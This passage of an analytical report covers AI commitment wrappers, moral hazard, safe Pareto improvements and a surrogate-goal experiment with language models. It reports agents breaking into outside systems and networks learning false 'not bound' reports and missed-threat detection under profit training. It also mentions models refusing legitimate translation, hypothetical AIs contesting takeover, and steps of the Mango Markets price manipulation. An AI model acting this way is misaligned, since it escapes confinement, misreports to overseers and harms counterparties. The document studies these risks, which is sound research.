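The other player also has to know that the network can act only through the wrapper. The wrapper's text can't show that, because it doesn't list the network's connections or passwords. A host that both firms trust could run the network on a machine whose only connection leads to the wrapper, and certify this. Developers can fail to confine an agent even when they intend to. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had broken into outside organisations' systems (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026; Anadolu Agency, July 2026).

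Incomplete checking still helps when the firm has also paid a deposit. The deposit has to cover the largest ratio of gain to detection probability among the side actions that remain possible, so blocking a side action can reduce the deposit required. Suppose the network can send hard-to-trace messages, worth 1 with a detection probability of 0.01, and can delay paying an invoice, worth 1 with a detection probability of 0.5. The deposit has to be 100, but 2 is enough if the host blocks the messages.

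## Changing the facts that the commitment depends on

A host can block a network's messages, but it can hardly block ordinary business decisions, such as when to advertise. Some of those decisions affect whether a promised payment comes due. An agent can then avoid the payment by changing the fact that its wrapper's rule refers to, without making a false report or breaking the rule.

Suppose the sensor buyer builds smoke alarms. The seller accepts a lower price, and in return the buyer's wrapper will pay a bonus of $10,000 if the buyer sells more than 1,000 alarms in the quarter. The wrapper gets the sales figure from an outside accountant, so the network can't misreport it. Both firms think there is a 50% chance that sales will pass 1,000, so the bonus is worth $5,000 on average.

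The network also runs the buyer's marketing. If it postpones an advertising campaign, the buyer loses about 40 sales at a profit of $25 each, or $1,000, and the chance of passing 1,000 sales falls to 0.2. The expected bonus drops from $5,000 to $2,000. On average, the buyer gains $2,000 after the lost profit, and the seller loses $3,000. The accountant's figure is still correct, and the wrapper still pays exactly when its text requires.

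In general, if a wrapper pays B when X happens, and the network can lower the probability of X from p to p′ at a cost c, then lowering it is profitable when

c < B(p − p′).

Economists call this problem moral hazard. A contract changes what an outcome costs one party, and that party then behaves differently, like a driver who takes less care once he has insurance. The cost c includes whatever the buyer loses when X doesn't happen. If each alarm earned $80 instead of $25, postponing the campaign would cost $3,200, and the buyer would run it on time.

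The seller can interfere too. If it can raise the chance of the bonus by 0.3 for $1,000, say by buying alarms through a reseller, its expected bonus rises by $3,000. If both firms interfere, the chance returns to one half and each has wasted $1,000.

Training the network on quarterly profit would teach it to postpone campaigns whenever a bonus is pending, even if nobody instructs it to.

### Which facts an agent gains from changing

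One can look for such weak points by drawing causes and effects. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use diagrams with a node for the agent's decision, one for its payoff and one for each other relevant fact. Arrows run from causes to their direct effects. For the bonus, the diagram looks like this:

```
market demand ──┐
                ├──> sales ──> over 1,000? ──> bonus ──> buyer's profit
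campaign date ──┘      └───────────────────────────────────────^
```

The network decides the campaign date. The lower line is there because each sale also earns the buyer money directly.

Everitt and colleagues define an "instrumental control incentive" on a fact X. Roughly, an agent has one if its payoff would change when X took the value that some other decision would have given it, while everything else stayed the same. When the buyer postpones the campaign, it loses $1,000 in profit and expects to pay $2,000, for a total cost of $3,000. If the lost profit stayed the same but "over 1,000?" had the odds it would have had with the campaign on time, the cost would rise to $6,000. The buyer therefore has an instrumental control incentive on whether sales pass 1,000.

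They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the payoff. Here the path runs from the campaign date through sales, the threshold and the bonus to profit. Market demand also affects profit, but no arrow leads to it from the campaign date, so the buyer can't control demand even though it would benefit from doing so.

The two directions of the theorem differ in strength, as the proofs of an earlier version in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) show. If there is no path, the incentive is absent whatever numbers one attaches to the diagram. If there is a path, the incentive exists for at least one set of numbers, but not necessarily for all.

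Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of incentives and that it requires knowing the causal relationships first. If postponing cost the buyer $4,000, the buyer would still have an incentive under their definition, because the bonus would still affect profit, but would run the campaign on time anyway. Predicting this requires the inequality as well as the diagram.

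A designer can cut the path from the system's decision to its reward either before X or after it. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It may learn to shift users' opinions, because users with stronger emotions may click more predictably. The paper proposes cutting the path after X, which here is the users' opinions, by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts users would have made with their original opinions. The system then gets no reward for changing opinions, but it can still change them by accident, because its recommendations still affect them.

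The same is true of the bonus. If an insurer agrees to pay it in return for a fixed fee, the buyer no longer gains by missing the threshold. But the buyer may still postpone the campaign for some other reason, which reduces the seller's chance of a bonus by the same amount. Only cutting the link between the decision and X prevents both.

### A price that a trader moved

In October 2022 a trader, Avraham Eisenberg, obtained over $100 million from a program that ran as written. Mango Markets was a crypto trading platform run by smart contracts. It lent to users against the market value of their positions on the platform and required no other security. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) describes what he did:

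1. He opened two accounts and took opposite positions in a contract that tracked the price of MNGO, the platform's own token. One position gained if the price rose and the other if it fell.
2. He bought large quantities of MNGO on three other trading platforms, which pushed up the price.
3. He borrowed against the position that had gained.
4. He sold the MNGO, the price fell, and he borrowed against the other position.

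By the end he had borrowed nearly everything on the platform. The program had used MNGO's actual trading price, so there was no false report for it to detect.

The inequality shows why this could be profitable even if moving the price was expensive. Suppose it costs $10 million to push a token from $1 to $5. A trader with a position of 1 million tokens can then borrow $4 million more, which is less than the cost. With 20 million tokens, he can borrow $80 million more. A user who can choose the size of his position can therefore also choose B in the inequality.

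Eisenberg used the program, but the program bound the lender, which lost the money. In the smoke alarm example, the bound party changes the condition that its own promise depends on.

The courts have not settled whether what Eisenberg did was a crime. A New York jury convicted him in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the first two convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud, leaving prosecutors to decide whether to retry him on the vacated charges (Bloomberg Law, *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case*, 2025). According to WilmerHale, the judge found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price, but that prosecutors hadn't shown the offences took place in New York. On wire fraud, the judge found too little evidence of any false statement. The platform had no rule against manipulation and no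 formal requirement to repay.

Prosecutors have appealed the acquittal. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that they argued in a December 2025 brief that the word "borrow" implies an intent to repay, and that the platform's user guide told borrowers to pay interest. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), published on 26 November, mentions no decision on the appeal. It reports that ten days earlier another New York judge relied on the Eisenberg ruling to acquit two brothers charged with exploiting Ethereum's software to obtain $25 million. She held that frustrating the "spirit" of a system isn't in itself fraud. A firm that relies on another firm's wrapper therefore can't assume that criminal law will protect the purpose of the deal.

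A currency case is closer to the bonus, because the bound party traded in the market that set its own contract's price. In 2011 a large bank agreed to sell a client about £2.25 billion at the 3 p.m. "fix", a benchmark exchange rate. The bank's traders began buying pounds before the client placed the order, and bought £1.2 billion in the last six minutes before the fix. The pound reached its highest price of the day at 3 p.m., and the bank made about $7 million. A jury convicted Mark Johnson, the bank's head of currency trading, of fraud in 2017. An appeals court later overturned the conviction, because the Supreme Court had rejected the legal theory behind it and the prosecutors' other theory was weak.

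The bank had to get the pounds from somewhere, and WilmerHale points out that buying ahead can be legitimate and can even get the client a better price. A diagram of this deal would have a path from the bank's purchases through the fix to its profit, but that wouldn't show why the bank bought. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an incentive to control a fact, which depends on whether the agent would benefit from controlling it, from intention, which depends on why the agent chose its policy. An outsider who sees only the purchases has trouble telling whether the bank was protecting itself or manipulating the fix, and a seller who sees only that an advertising campaign started late has the same trouble working out why.

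### The agent around the device

Leskelä mentions Soviet nuclear control systems as an example of an automatic commitment device, presumably built so that sensor readings alone could trigger retaliation. But such a device "doesn't remove the intelligent agent from the equation", since a clever agent may be able to prevent the trigger from ever occurring. If one agent is much more capable than the other, the weaker one may not be able to foresee how the stronger one would do this.

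The agent can also change these facts before it makes the commitment. Suppose the buyer cancels its campaign a week before it offers the bonus. The seller gives up $4,000 of the price for a bonus it values at $5,000, but the cancellation has already lowered the chance of passing 1,000 to 0.2, so the bonus is worth only $2,000. An auditor who watches the buyer only from the day of signing will find nothing wrong, so the diagram has to include decisions made before the contract.

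Full disclosure would solve this, but Leskelä considers it too strict a requirement. An agent can describe its intentions accurately without disclosing a process it started earlier and no longer controls. Even a tiny difference between two agents' beliefs could matter in ways that neither could predict or easily check.

Simple triggers also go off when nobody wants them to. Leskelä notes that weather anomalies have led to mistaken near-launches of nuclear weapons. Similarly, a wrapper might cancel all of a customer's orders if a payment confirmation doesn't arrive by midnight. If a technical fault delays one confirmation in a hundred, the chance of at least one mistaken cancellation in 200 deals is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A competitor could also cause the fault to break up the partnership. The designer needs a good model of the environment and the other players to choose good triggers,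 so a device that is simple to read may still be hard to design.

### Conditions out of the agent's reach

The most direct remedy is to choose a condition that the bound party can't influence. For example, the bonus could depend on national smoke alarm sales, as counted by an industry body. A buyer with 1% of the market would gain almost nothing by postponing its campaign.

The national figure only approximates what the firms care about, which is the buyer's own sales. Suppose each is good in half of all quarters, and they agree in 80% of quarters. Then in 10% of quarters the buyer has poor sales but still pays the bonus, and in another 10% the buyer has good sales but the seller gets no bonus. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk.

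Many useful conditions also have to be ones that somebody can influence. A bonus for a low failure rate is meant to make the seller more careful, and a program that cooperates only with cooperators is meant to influence what the opponent submits. These promises need a condition that the other side can influence but the bound party can't, which is harder to find. Leskelä thinks simple automatic mechanisms suit destructive threats better than complex trade deals.

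Whether a condition is safe from manipulation also depends on how much money is at stake. Mango's users may have seen the price of MNGO as an outside fact because other platforms set it, but manipulating it became profitable once the loans were large enough.

### Checking how the condition came about

The firms could instead keep the original condition and have an auditor examine afterwards why it failed. Suppose the auditor detects a deliberate postponement with probability d, and the buyer then owes the full $10,000 whatever its sales. In thousands of dollars, a buyer who postpones expects to lose

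1 + 10d + 2(1 − d) = 3 + 8d,

compared with 5 for a buyer who runs the campaign on time. Postponing stops being profitable once d reaches 0.25. If the auditor also wrongly blames an honest buyer with probability 0.1, the honest buyer's expected cost rises to 5.5, and d has to be about 0.31.

This gives up much of the wrapper's appeal. The payment must wait for the audit, and the seller must trust an auditor's judgment as well as a few lines of code. The auditor also needs a standard to judge by, because the buyer may have had an ordinary reason to postpone, such as a late delivery of packaging. The firms can help by listing in advance which changes to the marketing plan count as manipulation. In the Mango case, the lack of such rules helped the defendant. Steptoe suggests that clearer rules or binding terms might have brought the brothers' conduct closer to the kinds of market manipulation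 that courts already punish.

Prosecutors in the Eisenberg appeal stress that people could change or pause the Mango program, and did so in response to his scheme. That power is useful in an emergency, but anyone who has it can also stop a payment that is due, so the program's text alone doesn't determine what will happen.

### Pricing the manipulation in

A seller who expects the buyer to postpone can value the bonus at $2,000 and lower the price by no more than that. This protects the seller, but the buyer now gets at most $2,000 for a promise that costs it $3,000 in expected bonus and lost profit. The buyer does better not to offer the bonus, so its own ability to manipulate can prevent a deal whose honest version would have suited both firms.

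The firms can also shrink the bonus until manipulation is no longer profitable. By the inequality, the bonus can be at most $1,000/0.3, or about $3,333. The chance of passing 1,000 then stays at one half, so the bonus has an expected value of about $1,667. That may be too little if, for example, the seller wanted the bonus to cover the cost of keeping spare stock.

Replacing the threshold with a payment of $5 per alarm works better here. With sales of about 1,000, the seller still expects about $5,000, but postponing the campaign would save the buyer only 40 × $5 = $200 and cost it $1,000. Under the original contract, the 1,001st alarm cost the buyer $10,000, so a small drop in sales was worth much more. Some promises can't be divided up like this, such as a firm's promise to supply only one customer.

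To set any of these prices, the seller has to know what manipulation costs and how far it would move the odds. The network may have better estimates of both than the seller, and it may find a cheaper method later. The seller also has to know what else depends on the same fact. If the buyer has promised each of ten suppliers a $3,333 bonus on the same condition, postponing the campaign once still costs $1,000 but saves the buyer about $10,000. A supplier that didn't know about the other nine contracts could check its own and conclude that the bonus was small enough to be safe.

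## Commitments designed to hold however the network plays

To price a bonus, a seller has to guess what the buyer's network will do. Some commitments avoid that guess by using a wrapper that lets the network choose freely and fixes only the outcome of each choice. If both sides like the new outcome of every choice at least as much as the old one, neither side can lose, whichever choice the network makes.

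Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, developed this idea for players who hand a game over to representatives, much as a firm's owner hands decisions to a manager. By default, the players would tell their representatives to play as well as they can. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the players could agree on other instructions, such as to ignore certain moves or to value outcomes differently, and be sure that nobody ends up worse off. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, or SPI. (Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it benefits somebody and harms nobody.)

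DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives a general definition. Let P be a set of ways in which the agents might play, and let T turn each of them, p, into another way of playing, T(p). Then T is an SPI on P if

Uᵢ(T(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every player i and every p in P,

where Uᵢ is player i's payoff. Nobody has to know which p will occur, just as a guarantee about a wrapper holds without anybody knowing which network is inside.

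### Playing for tokens

In an example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, melting sea ice has opened a passage between two countries. Each country already owns part of it, but most of it is disputed. Each chooses whether to claim the whole passage or only the disputed part, and whether to do so by sending its navy or by making an announcement. A country always does better by announcing a claim to the disputed part than by claiming everything, whatever the other country does. That leaves four likely outcomes, with country 1's payoff first:

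| | Country 2 announces | Country 2 sends its navy |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 announces** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Country 1 sends its navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Both countries would like to rule out war, but they may not be able to agree on what to do instead. If each expects to be the one that gets 5, no agreement can satisfy both, because no outcome of the full game gives them more than 7 in total.

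They can still agree to choose tokens instead of actions. Each country secretly writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. The words have no effect of their own, but the countries have committed to a table that turns each pair of words into a lottery over real actions. Some of these lotteries include an outcome that neither country would choose on its own, in which both claim the whole passage, one with its navy and the other only by announcement. The country that uses its navy gets 8, and the other gets −1.

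| Papers (country 1, country 2) | What the countries then do | Old payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, announce | Both claim everything. Country 1 is the one with the navy two times in three, country 2 one time in three | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Announce, navy | The same with the countries swapped | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Announce, announce | Both announce a claim to the disputed part 20% of the time. Otherwise both claim everything, and a coin decides who sends the navy | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
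| Navy, navy | A coin decides between war over the disputed part and two announcements | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

In the top row, country 1 gets 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × (−1) = 5 and country 2 gets 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 8 = 2. Every payoff v in the original table has become 0.6v + 2, which is at least as large as v because no original payoff is larger than 5.

The 2025 workshop version of the paper gives −5.5 for the worst cell, based on mixing two announcements with probability 3/8 and war with probability 5/8. But the formula gives 0.6 × (−10) + 2 = −4, which corresponds to an even mixture. The error matters because the argument requires the two games to have exactly the same form. In the original game's symmetric equilibrium, each country sends its navy with probability 3/13, or about 23%. With −4 in the worst cell, that probability stays the same, but with −5.5 it falls to about 19%.

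Sauerberg and Oesterheld need two assumptions about how the countries play, both of which they take over from Oesterheld and Conitzer:

1. Dominated actions don't matter. An action is strictly dominated if another action gives the player more whatever the others do. Removing such an action doesn't change how the players play the rest of the game.
2. Players play games of the same form in the same way. Two games have the same form if their actions match up one to one, and each player's payoffs in one game are its payoffs in the other, multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. (Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit are related like this.) The assumption covers games that contain no strictly dominated actions.

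The first assumption implies that the countries ignore claims to the whole passage. The second implies that a country that would have sent its navy writes "navy". So the countries reach the improved version of whichever of the four outcomes they would have reached.

A neural network may violate the second assumption. It may respond to the wording of a problem as well as its payoffs, and play a paper game differently from a naval crisis. A wrapper can avoid relying on the assumption by describing the same crisis to the network in either case:

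```
def token_wrapper(opponent):
    move = model.choose(crisis)            # "announce" or "navy"
    if opponent.code == my.code:
        return token_outcome(move, opponent.move)
    else:
        return move
```

If both countries run this wrapper, each does at least as well as if both had carried out the moves their networks returned. This guarantee holds for all four possible pairs of moves, but it doesn't cover whether the networks would have returned the same moves without the wrapper. A network that has learned what the wrapper does with its answer may answer differently, and this is how a safe Pareto improvement can leak.

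Anyone who watches the game can check whether the countries kept to their table, so a court could enforce it, or the countries could rely on their reputations. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, the players give their representatives new goals, and outsiders would have to look inside a representative to check its goals. That is a serious drawback when the representative is a neural network. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that token games need no assumptions about the process that picks the moves.

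Their paper also studies "disarmament", in which players promise not to use certain actions. Deciding whether an improvement exists is then NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. For token games with lotteries, a computer can answer the question efficiently.

Their strongest result applies to players who can credibly reveal what they would have done by default and jointly commit to act on that information. For these players, a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) exists whenever some outcome that remains after removing dominated actions is worse for somebody and better for nobody than another outcome. A wrapper that records the network's move before translating it comes close to this setup, provided the recorded move is what the network would have done by default.

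### Softer conflict and higher demands

The token game changes every payoff by the same formula. A simpler commitment would change only the worst outcome. Suppose the countries keep the original table but agree that if both send their navies, they will toss a coin to decide between war and two announcements, which is worth an average of −4 to each. Neither country is worse off for any given pair of moves, but sending the navy is now less risky. In the symmetric equilibrium, each country sends its navy with probability 3/7 (43%) instead of 3/13 (23%). The chance that both do so rises from about 5% to 18%, and each country's average payoff falls from 1.54 to 1.14.

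The token game doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by 0.6 and adding 2 never changes which move is best. However, it raises the average payoff from 1.54 to 2.92, which can change whether a country enters the dispute in the first place. A country that could get 2 by staying out would stay out of the original game but join the token game.

DiGiovanni compares the problem to moral hazard. An agent that expects an SPI to make conflict cheaper may demand more from the start. Its counterparts can foresee this, and they will take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems and whose agenda DiGiovanni wrote, has identified two conditions that counterparts might insist on:

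- **Participation independence:** the agent demands the same as it would have if its counterpart hadn't taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** the agent demands the same as it would have if it had known, before setting its demands, that the counterpart wouldn't take part.

The Center's example is an agent that demands 60% whether or not its counterpart participates, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart wouldn't. This agent satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence.

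For example, suppose two firms divide a market worth 100. Firm 2 always accepts a demand of 50 from firm 1, but accepts a demand of 60 only four times in five. If it refuses, they fight a price war that leaves both with nothing. Demanding 60 would give firm 1 an average of 48, so it demands 50.

Suppose that firms can agree in advance to replace a price war with a simulated one and abide by the result, which gives each of them 20. If firm 1 expects its counterpart to have joined such an agreement with probability r, demanding 60 is worth 48 + 4r, which is more than 50 once r exceeds one half. If most firms join, firm 1 therefore demands 60 from everyone. A firm then gets 36 on average if it joins and 32 if it stays out, so joining is better, but both kinds of firm got 50 before the agreement existed. Firm 1 also fights real price wars against one in five of the firms that stay out, whereas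 before it fought none.

`token_wrapper` satisfies participation independence because the network picks its move before the code checks who the opponent is. Code can't provide foreknowledge independence, because the network may have learned in training that most fights are now harmless. A firm could train its network only on the payoffs of real fights, but the other side can't see how the firm trained it.

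The Center regards it as an open question whether counterparts need foreknowledge independence. Participation independence is simple to justify, because a counterpart that joins is in no worse a bargaining position than if it had refused. The case for foreknowledge independence is less clear, though some researchers consider it important. One advantage is that if other agents never adopt the SPI, the agent's demands won't have risen, so real conflict won't have become more likely.

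DiGiovanni lists three reasons why an agent might decline an SPI that would leave everyone better off:

1. A counterpart that takes part might bargain harder because of it. Participation independence deals with this.
2. A counterpart that opts out might bargain harder against agents that it knows will take part.
3. The agents might insist on different improvements. Country 1 could propose a token table that favours country 1, for example, and country 2 one that favours country 2, and they would be bargaining again.

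According to DiGiovanni, an earlier proof shows that agents can avoid all three risks with what he calls renegotiation. Each agent makes the demand it would have made anyway, and if the demands clash, each proposes a less destructive way to settle the conflict. For example, two AIs might be bargaining over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device if refused. Both programs keep these demands, but when the demands clash, both propose that each side try to take over without the device, which is better for both.

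To avoid rewarding aggressive demands, an agent should settle only for outcomes that are no better for the other side than a complete concession would have been. The proof assumes that the agents commit independently, hold certain beliefs about those who opt out, and can check how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. That check isn't possible when a neural network sets a program's demands, because the program's text shows only when it will renegotiate, not how much the network would have demanded from another agent.

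An SPI is also safe only relative to the ways of playing in P. The token table improves on every way of playing the seaway game, but country 1 may have an option outside that game. It could send its fleet before anyone writes anything down, and expect country 2 to give way. If that works, country 1 gets 5 for certain, and the token game can't give it more. Caspar Oesterheld has described this as a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. One possible solution is to look for changes that improve on any set of strategies.

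### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals are a kind of SPI that deals with threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who has handed some decisions to an AI agent. A competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can prepare for such a threat by making his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

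Suppose Bob's departure is worth $300 to Alice, the advertising would cost her $100 and Bob $5,000, and his agent gives in to 60% of such threats. Alice expects to gain 0.6 × $300 − 0.4 × $100 = $140. Bob expects to lose 0.4 × $5,000 = $2,000 from threats she carries out, besides what he loses by giving in. If Alice threatens to burn $100 instead and the agent gives in just as often, she still expects $140, but Bob no longer loses the $2,000.

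Alice therefore has no reason to resist the arrangement, though she would if Bob committed his agent never to give in. Bob also doesn't have to estimate how likely she is to threaten him, which he would have to do if he wanted to offer her a fixed sum to leave him alone.

The agent has to treat the two threats almost exactly alike, or Alice will go back to threatening with advertisements. If it fails to recognise one burning threat in ten, and so ignores it, it gives in to only 54% of them, and Alice's expected gain falls to $116. DiGiovanni suggests that the agent could make up for such risks by treating a burned dollar as equivalent to slightly more than a dollar spent on harming Bob. In this example, the agent would have to give in to two thirds of the burning threats it recognises to bring the overall rate back to 60%.

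Bob could instead make his agent less willing to give in to real threats. But if Alice ignored the surrogate goal out of incompetence, Bob's agent would refuse real threats it would otherwise have given in to.

Alice might also make both threats at once. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann recommends choosing a surrogate goal that has as little as possible to do with the original one, so that a single act can't threaten both. If Bob's agent cared about preventing murders in general, a threat to kill Bob would target both goals. Even with unrelated goals, a threatener who wants the biggest possible threat might threaten both.

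The order of Bob's decisions matters too. If his agent adopts the surrogate goal first and then decides how hard to bargain, it will be careful, because it cares whether Alice burns her money. If Bob fixes his demands first, knowing that the surrogate goal will later protect him, he can be reckless. The Center thinks the timing of surrogate goals would therefore be a priority if counterparts do insist on foreknowledge independence.

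### Testing surrogate goals on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond to threats to burn money as they do to ordinary threats. They had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, then people reviewed the scenarios twice and corrected most of them. Each scenario has three versions. In one scenario, a fraudulent company, ScamCo, wants a restaurant owner to buy an entry in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The third version contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

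The models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, had to choose between giving in and refusing. In early trials some of them never gave in to anything, which would have made the task trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote instructions that told the models to ignore harmless threats and to give in to highly effective ones. They sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often each model gave in. They compared three main methods:

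1. **A single prompt.** The researchers explained surrogate goals to the model, told it to treat the burning of $1,000 like $1,000 spent on harming the user, and gave it labelled examples of the different kinds of threat.
2. **Fine-tuning**, which is further training on examples. The training data paired each surrogate threat with answers that a model had given to the matching ordinary threat. Only GPT-3.5 went through this, with 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. In one variant, the answers came from GPT-4 and discussed surrogate goals.
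3. **Three steps in separate contexts.** One call to the model detects whether the text contains a surrogate threat, another translates that threat into an ordinary one, and a third responds to the result. The researchers also tried a version in which they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do the translation.

The three-step method is a wrapper:

```
def surrogate_wrapper(text):
    if model.detects_burning_threat(text):
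        text = model.translate(text)
    return model.respond(text)
```

The detection prompt has the model check whether there is a coercive threat, whether it involves literally burning banknotes and whether the money belongs to the threatener. The researchers had to specify literal burning because some models took "burning money" to mean wasting it. The translation prompt tells the model to change the threat and copy everything else word for word. In one of its examples, an author threatens to burn $500,000 unless a publisher spends more on promotion. In the translation, the author threatens to leave the publisher, which would also cost the author $500,000.

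### Measuring the difference

For each scenario s, let p₀(s) be the probability that the unmodified model gives in to the ordinary threat, and let p₁(s) be the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The error is the average of (p₁(s) − p₀(s))² over all scenarios.

The researchers can't observe these probabilities, only 20 answers of each kind, and random variation in the answers makes the difference look larger than it is. Suppose a model gives in to both threats exactly half the time. With 20 answers each, the squared difference between the observed rates will average 0.025, which corresponds to a difference of about 16 percentage points, although the true difference is zero. The researchers correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the random part:

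(x̄ − ȳ)² − sₓ²/20 − s_y²/20,

where x̄ and ȳ are the observed rates and sₓ² and s_y² are the sample variances of the answers. The corrected estimate is right on average, but it can be negative when the true difference is small. A true error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

### Results

Fine-tuning matched the models' responses to ordinary threats best, the three-step method came a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. This ranking held for all the models. But the comparison between fine-tuning and the three-step method isn't quite fair, because the researchers could fine-tune only GPT-3.5, which often refused to translate threats. It gave usable responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios, so they greyed out its three-step results in their charts. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on GPT-4's.

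A surrogate goal shouldn't change anything else the agent does. To test this, the researchers generated another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat, such as a fire in a building or an artist burning banknotes in protest. They measured how much each method changed the models' choices in these scenarios.

| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change where nobody makes a threat |
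|---|---|---|
| Three steps | Close second | 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Single prompt, model reasons before answering | Much worse | Just over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Single prompt, immediate answer | Much worse | Over 10% |

Oesterheld and colleagues consider a change of over 10% unacceptable in most circumstances. They found that fine-tuning and the three-step method caused no measurable change in responses to ordinary threats, while the single prompt changed them noticeably. The three-step method did well on pointless threats with every model, and the fine-tuned models generally did too, but the single prompt's effect varied by model.

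Fine-tuning and the three steps had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. With the single prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse, apparently because it refused more questions, but GPT-4 did as well as before. Truthfulness scores fell only with the single prompt, and only for a few models.

Finally, the researchers asked the models whether they agreed with statements on topics such as seeking power or wealth. The answers hardly changed, but this is weak evidence because the models refused so often that only 197 of the 2,200 statements had a valid answer from every combination of model and method. The single prompt also made GPT-4 refuse far more statements.

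### Why separate contexts matter

The third call in the wrapper receives only the translated text, so it can't respond to the burning threat or the explanation of surrogate goals. If the researchers had instead asked the model to detect, translate and respond in one long answer, it would have seen both when deciding whether to give in. It might then have refused more often because burned money doesn't hurt the user, or it might have reasoned in the style of a game theory textbook.

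This limits how much the errors of the first two calls can matter. Let d be the probability that detection misses a surrogate threat, and let t be the probability that the translation goes wrong after detection has succeeded. A translation is correct if the model gives in to the translated threat with the same probability p₀ as to the matching ordinary threat. Both steps succeed with probability (1 − d)(1 − t). If either fails, the model gives in with some other probability, r. Overall, it gives in with probability

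p₁ = (1 − d)(1 − t)p₀ + [1 − (1 − d)(1 − t)]r.

Subtracting p₀ from both sides gives

|p₁ − p₀| = [1 − (1 − d)(1 − t)] × |r − p₀| ≤ 1 − (1 − d)(1 − t),

because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. If detection and translation each fail 5% of the time, the agent's responses to surrogate and ordinary threats differ by at most 9.75 percentage points. To keep the difference under 3 points, each step may fail about 1.5% of the time. The bound doesn't depend on how the model decides whether to give in, so nobody has to understand that decision.

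Somebody still has to know d and t, which the wrapper's text doesn't reveal. Alice can see from the code that the third call is isolated, but she has to test the first two calls or trust Bob about them. Translation is also harder to check than detection. A person can easily tell whether a letter threatens to burn money, but it takes many samples to find out whether the model would respond to the translated threat as it would to the original.

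GPT-3.5's refusals show how large t can be. It gave no usable response in 46 of 101 scenarios, even though the translation prompt told it never to say that it couldn't do the task. The researchers could leave those scenarios out, but a working agent has to do something when its translation fails. If it passes on the original text, the third call receives a harmless threat and will probably ignore it. An agent that failed this often would ignore nearly half of all surrogate threats, and Alice would go back to threatening with advertisements. The wrapper could instead respond to failed translations by giving in at the model's average rate for ordinary threats. That would keep surrogate threats about as effective as ordinary ones on average, though not in each case.

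The experiment used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from November 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from 2024, so newer models may well translate better and refuse less. Nothing rewarded the models for misreporting, so the study measures only accidental leakage. A firm that trained its detector on its own profit would teach it to miss surrogate threats, because giving in to ScamCo costs the restaurant owner money and ignoring a threat to burn banknotes costs him nothing. Networks learn to make false "not bound" reports for the same reason.

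The scenarios also made the right response easy to identify, because giving in to one threat corresponds to giving in to the other. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that real targets have more options. A business facing a negative advertising campaign can respond with positive advertisements, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burned money would be. A threat may also draw in a third party that the surrogate threat leaves out. They suggest that future tests could directly measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

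## What it costs to keep strategic choices in the program

The three-step wrapper for surrogate goals had little or no effect on the models' scores in standard tests, but it left the main decision, whether to give in, to the network. Wrappers that make decisions in code can reduce performance more. Each choice that a firm moves from the network into the code closes a leak, but the firm loses any advantage the network had in making that choice.

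If the sensor buyer's wrapper always uses the standard delivery terms, the model can no longer pick the permitted terms that are worst for the seller. But it also can't get $2 off the price by choosing a delivery date that this seller prefers and that suits the buyer just as well.

### A break-even rule

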